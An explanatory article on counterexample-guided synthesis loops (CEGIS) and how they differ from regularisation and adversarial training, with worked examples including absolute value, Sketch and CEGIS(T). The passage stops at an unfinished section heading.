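# Counterexample-guided learning loops and how they guard against overfitting

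## How the loop works

A counterexample-guided learning loop builds a program or a model by repeated correction. A learner proposes a candidate that handles every example collected so far, and an adversary searches for an input on which that candidate fails. If the adversary finds one, the input joins the collection and the learner proposes a new candidate. The loop ends when the adversary finds no such input. Researchers use these loops to fill gaps in computer programs, to certify control systems, and to harden image classifiers and language models against attack. The loop is meant to counter overfitting, a weakness of all learning from examples, where a candidate can fit every example in its training set and still fail on inputs outside it.

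A specification defines which outputs are acceptable for each input. A counterexample is an input for which the candidate's output violates the specification. The specification has to be right, because the adversary can only find violations of it as written. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) illustrates this with sorting. If the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, the loop may produce a program that turns [3, 2, 4, 2, 1] into [5, 5, 5, 5, 5]. If it also requires every output element to occur in the input, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] passes. If it further requires every input element to occur in the output, [1, 2, 3, 4, 4] still passes. More rounds of the loop would not help, because each of these outputs satisfies the specification it was checked against.

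### The problem and the pseudocode

Let e stand for whatever the learner is free to choose (a constant, a formula, the weights of a network), let P_e be the resulting program, and let φ be the specification. The task is to find an e that makes this true:

$$\exists e\ \forall x:\ \varphi(x, P_e(x))$$

In words, there is a single e for which the specification holds on every input x. The hard part is making it hold on every input. In an exercise from a 2026 University of Washington course on solvers (programs that search for values satisfying a set of constraints), the goal is to find a constant c such that c·x = x + x for all integers x. A solver that receives only the equation, with both c and x left open, returns c = 0 and x = 0. This satisfies the equation but is useless, because c = 0 fails for every other x. The solver finds the intended answer, c = 2, only when the learner chooses c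 and the adversary chooses x.

Solvers are good at finding values and much worse at formulas that mix "there is" with "for every". So the loop never poses the mixed question. It alternates between two plain searches, one for an e that works on a short list of inputs, and one for an input that breaks a particular e:

```
stored = []                     # counterexamples so far
repeat
    e = learner(stored)         # must meet the specification on all of stored
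    if there is no such e:      stop, "no candidate fits"
    x = adversary(e)            # an input where e breaks the specification
    if the adversary has none:  stop, answer e
    add x to stored
```

In program synthesis, the automatic generation of programs, this procedure goes by the name CEGIS, for counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which dates from 2008.

### An absolute value in four rounds

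A small case shows the loop at work. The program to find takes an 8-bit signed integer, a whole number from −128 to 127, and returns its absolute value. One input needs special treatment. The absolute value of −128 is 128, which does not fit in the range, so the specification asks for 127, the nearest number that does. (The documentation of the programming language Rust lists an operation with just this behaviour, under the name `saturating_abs`.)

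| Round | Stored inputs | Candidate | Counterexample | Output there | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | x | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| 2 | −5 | −x | 7 | −7 | 7 |
| 3 | −5, 7 | if x < 0 then −x, else x | −128 | −128 | 127 |
| 4 | −5, 7, −128 | if x = −128 then 127, else if x < 0 then −x, else x | none | | |

No counterexamples are stored in the first round, so any program is acceptable, and the learner offers the simplest. It is wrong on all 128 negative inputs, and the adversary happens to return −5. The second candidate flips the sign, which fixes −5 but breaks the positive numbers. The third is the one most programmers would write, and it is correct on 255 of the 256 inputs. It fails at −128 because 8-bit arithmetic negates a number by flipping every bit and then adding one. The pattern for −128 is 10000000, which flips to 01111111, and adding one gives 10000000 again, so negating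 −128 gives −128. The fourth candidate adds a guard for that input and is correct on all 256.

Each counterexample rules out the candidate that prompted it and, as Solar-Lezama points out, every other program that fails on the same input. Storing −5, for example, removes x, x + 1, "always 0" and every other program that does not map −5 to 5. This is why a few inputs can be enough. In another exercise from the University of Washington course, the learner fills five gaps in a function that returns the sign of a number. Each gap has three possible values, which gives 243 candidates, and two counterexamples (5 and −3) are enough for the learner to find the correct one.

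### Why the loop finishes, and when it may not

Bloem, Egly and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications*, give a short argument that the loop must stop if the class of candidates is finite and every candidate the learner proposes satisfies the specification on all stored inputs. When the adversary refutes a candidate with input x, x goes into the store. Every later candidate has to be right on x, so the refuted one can never come back, and each unsuccessful round eliminates at least one candidate. Each counterexample is also a new input, because the current candidate is right on everything already in the store. The number of unsuccessful rounds therefore cannot exceed the number of candidates or the number of inputs, whichever is smaller. For the absolute value, that means at most 256 unsuccessful rounds, however many programs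 the learner can write, and the trace had three.

The loop may take a very long time to stop, though, and it may stop because no candidate fits. In Solar-Lezama's example of a bad case, a program has one unknown constant c and must guarantee that x ≠ y + c for all x and y. No constant can do that, but each counterexample (x, y) rules out only the constant x − y, so the loop has to eliminate the constants one at a time. With 8-bit wrapping numbers, it needs 256 pairs before it can stop. With unbounded integers it never stops, because any finite list of pairs leaves some constant that fits. CEGIS works best when a wrong program fails on many inputs.

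Jha and Seshia (2015) stress in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* that there is no general guarantee for infinite classes. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) construct a failure small enough to follow by hand. The model has one parameter θ and outputs θ − x. The output must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and the learner picks the θ closest to zero that satisfies the stored inputs. The right answer is θ = 1. If the adversary returns 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N, the inputs are 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. Each is a genuine counterexample to the current θ, and each time the learner raises θ to exactly the new point. After every update θ fits all the stored counterexamples, but it only approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1.

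An adversary that returned the worst violation, x = 1, would have ended the loop at once. Boetius and colleagues prove that worst-case counterexamples guarantee termination for linear regression models and single neurons, provided the specification is also linear. They leave the question open for whole neural networks with bounded inputs. In their experiments, however, adversaries that stopped at the first counterexample caused no visible problems, and on the larger networks the loop usually finished sooner with them because each search took less computation.

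Neural networks bring a second difficulty, which is probably more important in practice. The termination argument requires a learner that is right on every stored input, but training a network only lowers a loss, a single number that adds up the errors over all the training examples. An adjustment that fixes fifty new counterexamples and breaks one old one will usually lower the loss, so a refuted behaviour can return and the adversary may find the same input twice. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counted how often a network got a training example right and later got it wrong. This happened repeatedly for some examples and never for others, even on a single task whose data did not shift. If the data shift towards whatever the adversary has found lately, the risk of forgetting grows and extends to the ordinary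 examples the network started with. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) addresses this by mixing original examples back in at each retraining, one for every four adversarial ones.

Another remedy is to call the adversary only after the loss has reached zero, as in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024). This restores the missing condition if training reaches zero loss, but there is no guarantee that it will. Boetius and colleagues describe a network on which gradient methods (those that adjust the weights in whatever direction lowers the error) cannot remove the counterexamples, because the error is flat around the worst of them and there is no such direction to follow.

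In *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis*, Polgreen, Abboud and Kroening (2020) used a neural network as the learner and kept a solver as the adversary. Their loop is not guaranteed to terminate, but the solver checks each program before the loop returns it, so any program it returns meets the specification. The counterexamples also nearly doubled the number of benchmark problems the network could solve.

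### What "no failures remain" can mean

The last lines of the pseudocode are ambiguous. When the adversary returns nothing, it may have established that no counterexample exists, or it may only have failed to find one. Jha and Seshia therefore distinguish two kinds of query. A "correctness query" returns either a reliable yes or a counterexample. A "counterexample query" returns a counterexample if the search finds one, and nothing otherwise.

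An adversary that can answer the stronger question is a sound verifier. It reports no failure only when none exists in the stated set of inputs. For the absolute value, running all 256 inputs is enough. For larger problems, a solver does the same job by showing that the constraints describing a failure have no solution. (Boetius and colleagues call this property completeness, and use "falsifier" for an adversary that lacks it.) The result is a proof, but it covers only the given specification and the stated inputs. A proof that a program sorts lists of up to ten elements does not show that it sorts lists of eleven.

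All other adversaries are heuristic and may return no counterexample for at least two reasons. The search may have stopped too soon. Suppose the adversary for the absolute value draws 100 inputs at random. The third candidate, wrong only at −128, passes with probability (255/256)^100, or about two times in three. More draws would help here, because each one lowers the chance of a miss.

Or the adversary may have stopped improving, in which case a larger budget may not help. Many heuristic adversaries use local search, starting at one input and moving to whichever nearby input makes the candidate's error larger. Against the third candidate, such a search started at 40 measures zero error at 39, 40 and 41. With no difference in error to guide it, the search stays at 40 whether it runs for ten steps or a thousand. An adversary that is itself a trained model can get stuck in a similar way, repeating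 attacks that no longer work. In either case, the curve of failures found per round flattens, just as it would if the candidate had become correct.

When a heuristic search finds no more counterexamples, that is weak grounds for stopping the loop, as an experiment by Boetius and colleagues shows. They repaired a network that reads handwritten digits, using a fast gradient-based adversary first and a sound verifier only when the adversary found nothing more. The verifier often found further counterexamples instead of confirming that the network was correct, and several more rounds of repair followed. The combination was still much quicker than using the verifier throughout, so there is a good case for searching with heuristic adversaries first.

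### Three kinds of overfitting

A candidate overfits its training inputs, in the usual sense, when it is right on the examples it started from and wrong elsewhere. For instance, if all the examples of absolute value are positive, the program x gets every one right but fails on negative numbers. Attacking the training examples does not by itself fix this. In adversarial training, where a model trains on inputs altered to make it fail, the model can fit the altered versions of its own training pictures and little beyond them. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) illustrates this "robust overfitting" on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Late in training, the error on attacked training pictures keeps falling while performance on the test pictures gets worse. The effect is stronger when the attacker may change the pixels more.

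The loop can overfit to the collected counterexamples, a risk that ordinary training doesn't have. After the first round of the trace, the learner could have proposed "if x = −5 then 5, else x", which handles only the stored input. The adversary would return −6, the learner would add a second special case, and the loop would need 128 of them to cover the negative numbers. With a sound verifier, this wastes time but does not produce a wrong answer, because the loop cannot stop early. On 64-bit integers, the loop would need too many special cases to finish in practice. The creeping parameter of Boetius and colleagues is the same fault in a continuous setting. The 2024 loop for neural controllers guards against it by also training on several points sampled near each counterexample, so that the network learns to behave well around the counterexample and not just at it.

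A candidate can also overfit to the adversary, so that it resists the failures one adversary finds but remains open to those another would find. If the adversary for the absolute value only tries numbers between −100 and 100, the third candidate passes every test, and more rounds will never reveal the failure at −128. A sound verifier rules this out within its stated set of inputs, but a heuristic adversary cannot. The problem doesn't show in the loop's own record, where a candidate that has overfitted to its adversary looks the same as one that has succeeded. Detecting it takes a second adversary that searches differently. Training against several adversaries at once helps only against the kinds of failure those adversaries can find. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) notes that the few earlier studies of robustness to multiple attacks assumed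 that the defender knew all of them in advance.

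## Why regularisation does not do the same work

The usual remedy for overfitting is regularisation, a penalty or limit that steers a learner towards simpler or smoother candidates. It needs no adversary, and it lowers the average error on new inputs from the same source as the training data, whereas the loop searches for any input on which the candidate fails, however rare. This difference hardly matters for some tasks and nearly disappears for one family of models, but for other tasks it determines whether the program is correct.

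### What a penalty buys

Most regularised learners minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}(\theta;\,x_i,y_i)\;+\;\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

The sum on the left is the average error of a model with parameters θ on n training examples. Ω(θ) measures how complicated the model is, and λ sets how strongly the model is penalised for it. For a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results, two choices of Ω are common. Lasso uses the sum of the absolute values of the weights (their L1 norm), and ridge regression uses the sum of their squares.

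Suppose ten measurements lie near a straight line, each slightly off. A ninth-degree polynomial can pass through all ten, while a line misses most of them by a little. But the polynomial's bends follow the measurement errors, so ten fresh measurements would produce quite different bends and almost the same line. The line therefore usually predicts an eleventh measurement better, and a penalty on complexity helps by favouring it.

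The benefit holds on average, and for an eleventh measurement from the same source as the first ten. The choice of λ has the same limits, because practitioners typically hold back part of the data, train on the rest, and keep whichever λ gives the lowest average error on the held-back part. This doesn't measure behaviour on inputs from other sources. Mądry and Kolter, in their tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, describe this as a general limitation of supervised learning, which measures performance by the fraction of mistakes in testing, although the inputs a system meets in use don't follow the distribution it trained on.

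### One wrong input in 4.3 billion

The absolute-value program from the 8-bit trace is a much harder case at 32 bits. The program "if x < 0 then −x, else x" is right on all 4,294,967,296 possible inputs except the lowest, −2,147,483,648, which it returns unchanged. The specification, as before, requires the nearest number that fits, 2,147,483,647.

Suppose a learner receives a million inputs drawn uniformly at random, together with the right outputs. The chance that the bad input is among them is

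$$1-\left(1-2^{-32}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00023$$

or about 0.02%. In all other cases the program with a guard for −2,147,483,648 and the program without one fit the data equally well, and a preference for simplicity selects the program without, which is wrong. A larger λ makes the preference stronger, and λ = 0 leaves a tie. Even a sample that happens to contain the bad input may not be enough. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, the guard removes an error of one in a million, so the learner will still leave it out if the penalty for an extra branch is greater than a millionth.

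By regularisation's own standard, an error rate of about 0.00000002% is very good, but that figure assumes uniform inputs, and real inputs are rarely uniform. Bill Pugh described how Java programs run into this case in *Is Math.abs broken?*, a September 2006 post on The FindBugs Blog. Programs often sort objects into numbered buckets by taking an object's hash code (a 32-bit number computed from its contents), applying the absolute value, and keeping the remainder after division by the number of buckets. If the hash code is −2,147,483,648, the bucket number is usually negative and the program fails. Pugh called such an error "almost impossible to reproduce or find through testing". FindBugs, a tool that searches Java code for patterns of likely mistakes, found this pattern nine times in the commercial server BEA WebLogic 9.0 and ten times in another, IBM WebSphere 6.0.3.

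Pugh also warned against assuming that hash codes are evenly spread. Java hashes a string by starting from zero and, for each character in turn, multiplying the running total by 31 and adding the character's numerical code. The string "polygenelubricants" always hashes to exactly −2,147,483,648, a value that would have a one-in-4.3-billion chance of occurring if hash codes were evenly spread.

A solver acting as the adversary searches for a value of x that satisfies the constraints describing a failure, so it doesn't depend on luck. In 32-bit arithmetic, only one value satisfies them.

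A preference for short programs is still useful inside the loop because it discourages the learner from patching one counterexample at a time. It helps the learner choose a plausible candidate from among those that fit, and the adversary then checks whether that candidate is correct.

### Replacing the adversary with random samples

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, determined precisely what is lost when random tests replace the adversary. There, a learner tries to identify an unknown set, for example all pairs of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. The learner proposes a set, and the adversary either confirms that it matches exactly or returns a counterexample, an element that belongs to only one of the two sets. If the proposal is "the first hand has two or three cards of equal value", then a pair of twos against a pair of jacks is a counterexample.

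Now remove the adversary and draw random elements from some distribution D, each with a label saying whether it belongs to the unknown set. If the candidate is wrong on one of them, that element serves as the counterexample. If it is right on all of them, the learner stops and returns it. Let τ be the error rate the user will tolerate, and δ the acceptable chance of ending up with something worse. In round i, Angluin's procedure draws

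$$q_i=\left\lceil\frac{1}{\tau}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+i\,\ln 2\right)\right\rceil$$

samples. A candidate with an error rate of τ or more passes a single test with probability at most 1 − τ, so it passes all of them with probability at most

$$(1-\tau)^{q_i}\;\le\;e^{-\tau q_i}\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{2^i}$$

Adding this up over all rounds gives δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which never exceeds δ. The number of samples has to grow with i because each round is another chance for a bad candidate to pass by luck.

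With τ = 0.1% and δ = 1%, this takes only 5,299 samples in the first round and 11,537 in the tenth, no matter how many inputs exist or how complicated the candidate is. But the guarantee is much weaker. An adversary that always answers correctly establishes that the candidate has no errors, whereas the samples establish only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it errs on less than a fraction τ of inputs drawn from D. Leslie Valiant introduced this criterion, known as "probably approximately correct", in 1984.

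The chance of finding an error by sampling depends heavily on D, the distribution of test strings. Khmelnitsky, Haddad and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, used the sampled procedure to learn finite automata, which read a string letter by letter and accept or reject it. They generated test strings by adding random letters with a 1% chance of stopping before each one, which gives an average length of 99. Only about one string in 23,000 has more than 1,000 letters, so a candidate that got all of those wrong and every other string right would have an error rate of about 0.004%. Their experiments showed that the method copes with noisy data only if the random strings are long enough to cover a relevant part of the possible strings.

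In principle, more samples could catch the single bad input in the 32-bit program with 99% confidence. This would mean setting τ to one in 4,294,967,296, and the first round alone would then need about 22.8 billion uniform samples. Testing every input once takes less than a fifth as many runs and proves whether the program is correct on all of them.

Angluin also showed that learning a set exactly can take far more examples than learning it approximately. Suppose the unknown set contains a single n-bit string. Each time the learner proposes a string, the adversary can return that same string as the counterexample, which eliminates only that one guess. In the worst case the learner needs 2ⁿ − 1 proposals, or about 4.3 billion for 32 bits. The sampling learner needs a number of samples that grows only in proportion to n. If the unknown string appears among them, the learner returns it, and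 otherwise it returns any string that has not appeared. In the second case its answer is very probably wrong, but it still meets the criterion because neither the true string nor the guess is likely to be drawn later. The answer is therefore adequate for predicting labels, but not for identifying the unknown string.

### Where an adversary and a penalty coincide

The best argument that counterexample-guided learning and regularisation overlap comes from linear classifiers, where training against an adversary is a form of regularisation.

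Let the two classes be y = 1 and y = −1. The classifier computes the score w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, and predicts the class from its sign. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), falls as the margin grows. Now let an adversary add a shift d to the input, with each coordinate of d between −ε and ε. The margin becomes

$$y\,(w\cdot(x+d)+b)\;=\;m+\sum_j y\,w_j\,d_j$$

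The adversary can choose each coordinate separately. The smallest value the j-th term can take is −ε|w_j|, which it reaches at d_j = −ε·y·sign(w_j). Added over all coordinates, the margin falls by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), which is ε times the L1 norm of the weights. A smaller margin always means a larger loss, so the worst loss the adversary can cause is

$$\max_{|d_j|\le\varepsilon}\ \text{loss}\;=\;\log\!\left(1+e^{-\left(m-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\right)}\right)$$

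As a check, take w = (3, −1), b = 0, x = (1, 1) and y = 1, which gives a margin of 2. With ε = 0.25, the worst shift moves x to (0.75, 1.25), where the margin is 2.25 − 1.25 = 1. The formula also gives 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.

The adversary's best shift depends on the weights and the label but not on x, so no search is needed, and a term in the weights replaces the adversary exactly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived this formula for logistic regression in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They also showed that the term can be large because many tiny shifts add up across thousands of coordinates. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary pictures and 99% on pictures shifted in this way with ε = 0.25, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

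The same reduction works for other limits on the adversary. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the shift, the term is ε times the Euclidean length of w. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) gives a geometric form of the result by showing that, when linear classifiers can separate the classes, the one that withstands the largest shifts also has the smallest weights for a given margin.

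There is good evidence that the resemblance carries over to practice. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that adversarial training and Lasso can give identical solutions if the outputs are positive, the inputs average to zero and the weights are small enough. On records of 442 diabetes patients, the two methods' weights were almost indistinguishable across a range of settings. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) reports that when both methods were used to predict a trait of wheat plants from their genomes, adversarial training explained 35% of the variation and Lasso 38%. A penalty alone can also provide some of the robustness that adversarial training does. In *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018), logistic regression with a strong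 penalty and no adversary kept its ordinary error on 3s and 7s at about 4%. The same kind of attack fooled it 43% of the time with an L1 penalty and 64% of the time with a squared penalty.

Even here the match is imperfect, because Lasso adds its penalty outside the loss, while the adversary's term is inside it. The pressure to shrink the weights therefore depends on the margin left after the attack. At a remaining margin of 1, a small increase in ε‖w‖₁ raises the loss by 27% of that increase, and at a margin of 10 by less than 0.005%. The term has almost no effect on examples that the model already classifies with a large remaining margin. An ordinary L1 penalty applies the same pressure at any margin, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues regard it as the more pessimistic of the two.

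### Worst cases near the data

Linear models are a special case, but something of the overlap survives in neural networks. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the adversary alter the whole distribution of the data. This is distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the model with the lowest average loss under the worst distribution within a set distance of the real one:

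$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P:\,W(P,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\text{loss}(\theta;Z)\right]$$

Here P₀ is the distribution the data come from, Z is a data point, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Movement is typically measured as the square of the distance a data point travels. When ρ = 0, the adversary cannot change the distribution, and the problem is ordinary training. As ρ grows, the problem moves from the average case towards the worst case.

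For neural networks this is too hard to solve directly. Sinha and colleagues instead charge the adversary a price γ for each unit of movement, and replace the loss at each data point z₀ with

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\max_z\left[\text{loss}(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\right]$$

where c is the cost of moving z₀ to z. If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, the expression in brackets has a single peak. The adversary can climb to it from z₀ by following the gradient, so it reliably finds the worst point. That is unusual for attacks on neural networks, and it allows Sinha and colleagues to certify an upper limit on the worst average loss, for new data as well as the training set. Their training takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

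A high penalty for moving a point also keeps the moves short, so the efficient method covers only what Sinha and colleagues call "small to moderate" robustness. With a lower penalty, there may be many peaks, and the adversary can get stuck on a lower one. For networks built from ReLUs, a very common unit whose response has a sharp corner, they prove that finding the worst point is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

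The objective also remains an average. Suppose ρ = 0.01. The adversary can move all the data by a distance of 0.1, 1% of it by a distance of 1, or a millionth of it by a distance of 100. It can therefore reach a failure 100 units away, but doing so raises the error rate by at most one in a million, so a program that is wrong on one distant input would look almost perfect by this measure too.

### When the adversary may look anywhere

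Once the adversary can go far from the data, the learner needs a source of correct answers there, which adversarial training lacks. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the method to a learner that requests labels for new points from a labeller who copies them from nearby points. This is reasonable for a picture of a 3 with slightly altered pixels, but it fails for the absolute value, where a single step from −5 to −6 changes the answer from 5 to 6.

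It also fails for pictures once the shifts are large. With pixels between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.5, the adversary can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can label both the 3s and the 7s correctly. In the linear formula, any weight now takes away at least as much margin as it can add, so the learner does best by setting all the weights to zero and ignoring the picture. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues prove the equivalent result for linear regression and give the exact size of shift at which it happens.

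This conflict need not arise with a specification, because the required output changes with the input. The adversary for the absolute-value program may move from −5 to −2,147,483,648, and some program is still correct on both inputs. Distance alone doesn't make the task contradictory, so it doesn't push the learner towards a constant answer.

Replacing the adversary with a formula also stops working. It worked earlier because one shift was the worst for every input in a class. A program with branches, or a deep network, has different weaknesses on different inputs, and a measure of its overall size or smoothness won't locate them. For example, a penalty on length favours the wrong one of the two absolute-value programs. They differ on one input, and finding it requires a search.

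### Deciding what counts as a failure

A search is useful only if the adversary can recognise a failure. Jha and Seshia list this among the main differences between program synthesis and ordinary machine learning. A synthesised program must satisfy a formal specification, whereas machine learning usually minimises a cost function and tolerates some mistakes. Designing the oracle (their word for the adversary) is also part of solving a synthesis problem. Their theory assumes that the oracle's answers are correct.

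The absolute value function shows how much depends on that assumption. Java's standard library uses the program without the guard. According to the documentation in OpenJDK, the open-source implementation of Java, the result for −2,147,483,648 is that same negative number. Under that specification, the short program is correct and the guard would be a bug. OpenJDK's proposal *add Math.absExact* called this behaviour surprising and easy to overlook, and introduced another version that stops with an error instead. These two specifications and the one that asks for 2,147,483,647 differ only on that input, but the loop would return a different program for each.

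Often nobody has written down the specification. Pugh gave an example from Eclipse, a widely used programming environment, in which a line of code replaced the slashes in a piece of text with dots and then discarded the result. Keeping the result is the obvious repair, but it could break the program. The text may have been supposed to contain slashes, in which case the program worked only because the line had no effect, or other code may have come to depend on the error. Pugh said that tools such as FindBugs "don't actually know what your code is supposed to do". He advised programmers to work out and record the intended behaviour, then write a test that fails, and only then make the repair.

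For many machine learning tasks, we can't write a full specification. There is no formula for which pictures show a 7, for example. A person can judge individual pictures, but confirming that a classifier is right on every picture is much harder. Angluin thought it might be unreasonable to expect a human expert to do this correctly, and suggested random sampling as a practical substitute. Sampling brings back the weaker guarantee, which depends on D.

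The judge can also be wrong about a single case, and the loop tolerates such an error less well than regularisation does. Because the loop's learner must satisfy every stored counterexample, one wrong verdict is enough to rule out every correct program. A learner with a penalty can leave one mislabelled example unfitted and accept a slightly higher average loss.

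## Filling in incomplete programs with Sketch

Program synthesis can avoid relying on a fallible judge if the programmer writes the specification as a second program that is slow but easy to get right. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) introduced CEGIS in Sketch, a system built on this idea. The programmer supplies the slow reference program and an unfinished fast one, with holes (written `??`) in place of the difficult details. Sketch then looks for constants for the holes that make the two programs agree on every input.

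One of their examples is to find the rightmost 0 in a binary word. For 10100111 the output should be 00001000, with a single 1 marking the position. The reference program checks the bits one by one. A programmer may remember that there is a faster way, using additions, a negation and a bitwise "and", but not which numbers to add. That is enough to write the sketch:

```
~(x + ??) & (x + ??)
```

Here ~ flips every bit, and & keeps a 1 only where both sides have a 1. Sketch fills the holes with 0 and 1. For example, adding 1 to 10100111 gives 10101000, and flipping the original gives 01011000. Combining these with & gives 00001000, which marks the rightmost 0 in the original. If the reference program finds the rightmost 1 instead, Sketch fills the same holes with −1 and 0.

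### The two solver queries

Sketch translates both programs into Boolean circuits. It can do this because it accepts only finite programs, which have inputs of fixed size and stop after a bounded number of steps. Let P(x) be the output of the reference program and S(x, c) the output of the sketch with constants c in its holes. Sketch must find a single c such that P(x) = S(x, c) for every x.

The loop starts from one random input. In each round, a SAT solver (a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a Boolean formula) handles the learner's query on the stored inputs x₁ to xₙ:

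$$\text{find } c \text{ such that } P(x_1)=S(x_1,c)\ \wedge\ \dots\ \wedge\ P(x_n)=S(x_n,c)$$

The stored inputs are known numbers, so Sketch can work out the reference program's outputs beforehand and put only those in the formula. A complicated reference program therefore doesn't slow this query down. A second SAT solver takes the resulting c and handles the adversary's query:

$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } P(x)\neq S(x,c)$$

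Any solution is the next counterexample. If the solver establishes that there is none, Sketch returns the program.

Some solvers accept the mixed "there is, for every" formula directly. In *Program sketching*, Solar-Lezama (2012) gave four synthesis problems to two winners of the annual competition for such solvers. The 2006 winner took 94 seconds on the easiest problem, compared with 0.1 seconds for Sketch, and failed on the other three. The 2008 winner was about as fast as Sketch on two problems but ran out of memory on the other two, which Sketch solved in under five minutes each.

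### Reversing 64 bits

One benchmark in the 2006 paper, reversing the order of the bits in a 64-bit word, shows the scale of problem the loop can handle. A fast program can swap neighbouring bits, then neighbouring pairs, then groups of four, and so on, which takes six steps instead of 64. Each step shifts the word in both directions and uses a mask, a fixed pattern of bits, to choose which bits to take from each copy. The programmer writes the general form of a step and leaves holes for the number of steps, the masks and the shifts.

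The holes contain 522 unknown bits, so there are 2⁵²², or about 10¹⁵⁷, ways to fill them. The program has to be right on 2⁶⁴ inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Sketch finished in 59 rounds, using the random first input and 58 counterexamples. This took 99 seconds on a 1.3 GHz Pentium 3, including 91 seconds for the learner.

A harder case was one round of the encryption standard AES, which a fast program computes by looking up entries in four large tables. Solar-Lezama and colleagues left all 1,024 table entries blank, a total of 32,768 bits. Each input uses only 16 entries and gives little information about the rest, so the loop needed 655 iterations and took 79 minutes. The finished program was about 8% slower than the hand-tuned version in the OpenSSL library and more than 900 times as fast as the reference program.

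### Why a few inputs can be enough

The rightmost-zero sketch is small enough to work out by hand. It has two constants, a and b, so with 8-bit words there are 65,536 possible pairs. For the input 0, the output must be 1, which means ~a & b = 1. In the lowest bit position, a must have a 0 and b a 1. Each of the other seven positions allows any combination except a 0 in a with a 1 in b, which leaves three. This one input therefore cuts the number of possible pairs to 3⁷, or 2,187.

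The input 1 then forces the second-lowest bit of both constants to be 0, leaving 729 pairs. The inputs 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and 127 do the same for the remaining positions, each dividing the number of pairs by three, until only a = 0 and b = 1 are left. Eight inputs thus settle a program that has to be right on 256. With 32-bit words, 32 inputs of the same kind pick out one pair from 2⁶⁴, and the resulting program is right on all 4.3 billion inputs. (The loop may need more or fewer, because the adversary returns whatever failing input its solver happens to find.)

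Solar-Lezama calls the general version of this the "bounded observation hypothesis". For most sketches, a small set of inputs covers all the cases that matter, and any candidate that is right on those inputs is right on all inputs. If the sketch removes an element from a doubly linked list, for example, the cases are a middle element, the first element, the last element, and the only element in a list. The hypothesis is empirical. Across the benchmarks in *Program sketching*, the loop needed roughly one more round for every 15 doublings of the number of distinct candidates, although the fit was fairly loose.

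The loop fails when a sketch has too much freedom. One benchmark added two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table that the programmer had left blank. Each input determined only one entry, so the loop needed as many rounds as there were inputs.

So the number of examples needed depends on which candidates the learner may propose, and much less on how many inputs there are. Suppose the learner could also propose, for each of the 4.3 billion inputs, a program that is wrong on that input and correct on all others. Ruling out all of these programs would take an example for every input. The rightmost-zero sketch cannot express such special cases, which protects the learner from overfitting to the counterexamples.

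### Solving for constants

The basic loop handles large constants poorly. In *Counterexample Guided Inductive Synthesis Modulo Theories*, Abate, David and colleagues give the example of a function that must be negative when x is below 334,455 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the learner already knows that the program has the form "if x < ? then −1, else 0", and tries the constants 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the adversary returns the same numbers as counterexamples, each one removes only one candidate, and the loop fails 334,455 times before it succeeds.

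Their remedy, CEGIS(T), adds a solver for a particular theory T, such as linear arithmetic. When a candidate fails, the method replaces its constants with variables and the theory solver looks for values that would make it correct on every input. If the first candidate is "always 0", the template is "always v". No v is both negative and zero, so the method discards all constant functions at once. If the next candidate is "if x < 100 then −3, else 1", the template is "if x < v₁ then v₂, else v₃". Eliminating x from the specification leaves four conditions:

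$$v_2<0,\qquad v_3=0,\qquad (v_1>334454\ \text{or}\ v_3<0),\qquad (v_1<334456\ \text{or}\ v_2=0)$$

Since v₃ is 0, v₁ must be above 334,454. Since v₂ is negative, v₁ must be below 334,456. This gives v₁ = 334,455, and v₂ can be −1.

CEGIS(T) brings back the mixed question that CEGIS was meant to avoid, but only for a few constants in a fixed template. With a general-purpose theory solver, it solved 56 of 80 benchmarks within ten minutes each, compared with 35 for the plain loop. A version that used an elimination procedure for linear inequalities solved only 33, so the results depend heavily on the theory solver. The rival synthesiser CVC4 solved 30 overall, but it solved all seven of the long programs made of comparisons, while the best version of CEGIS(T) solved three.

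### Whether some counterexamples are better

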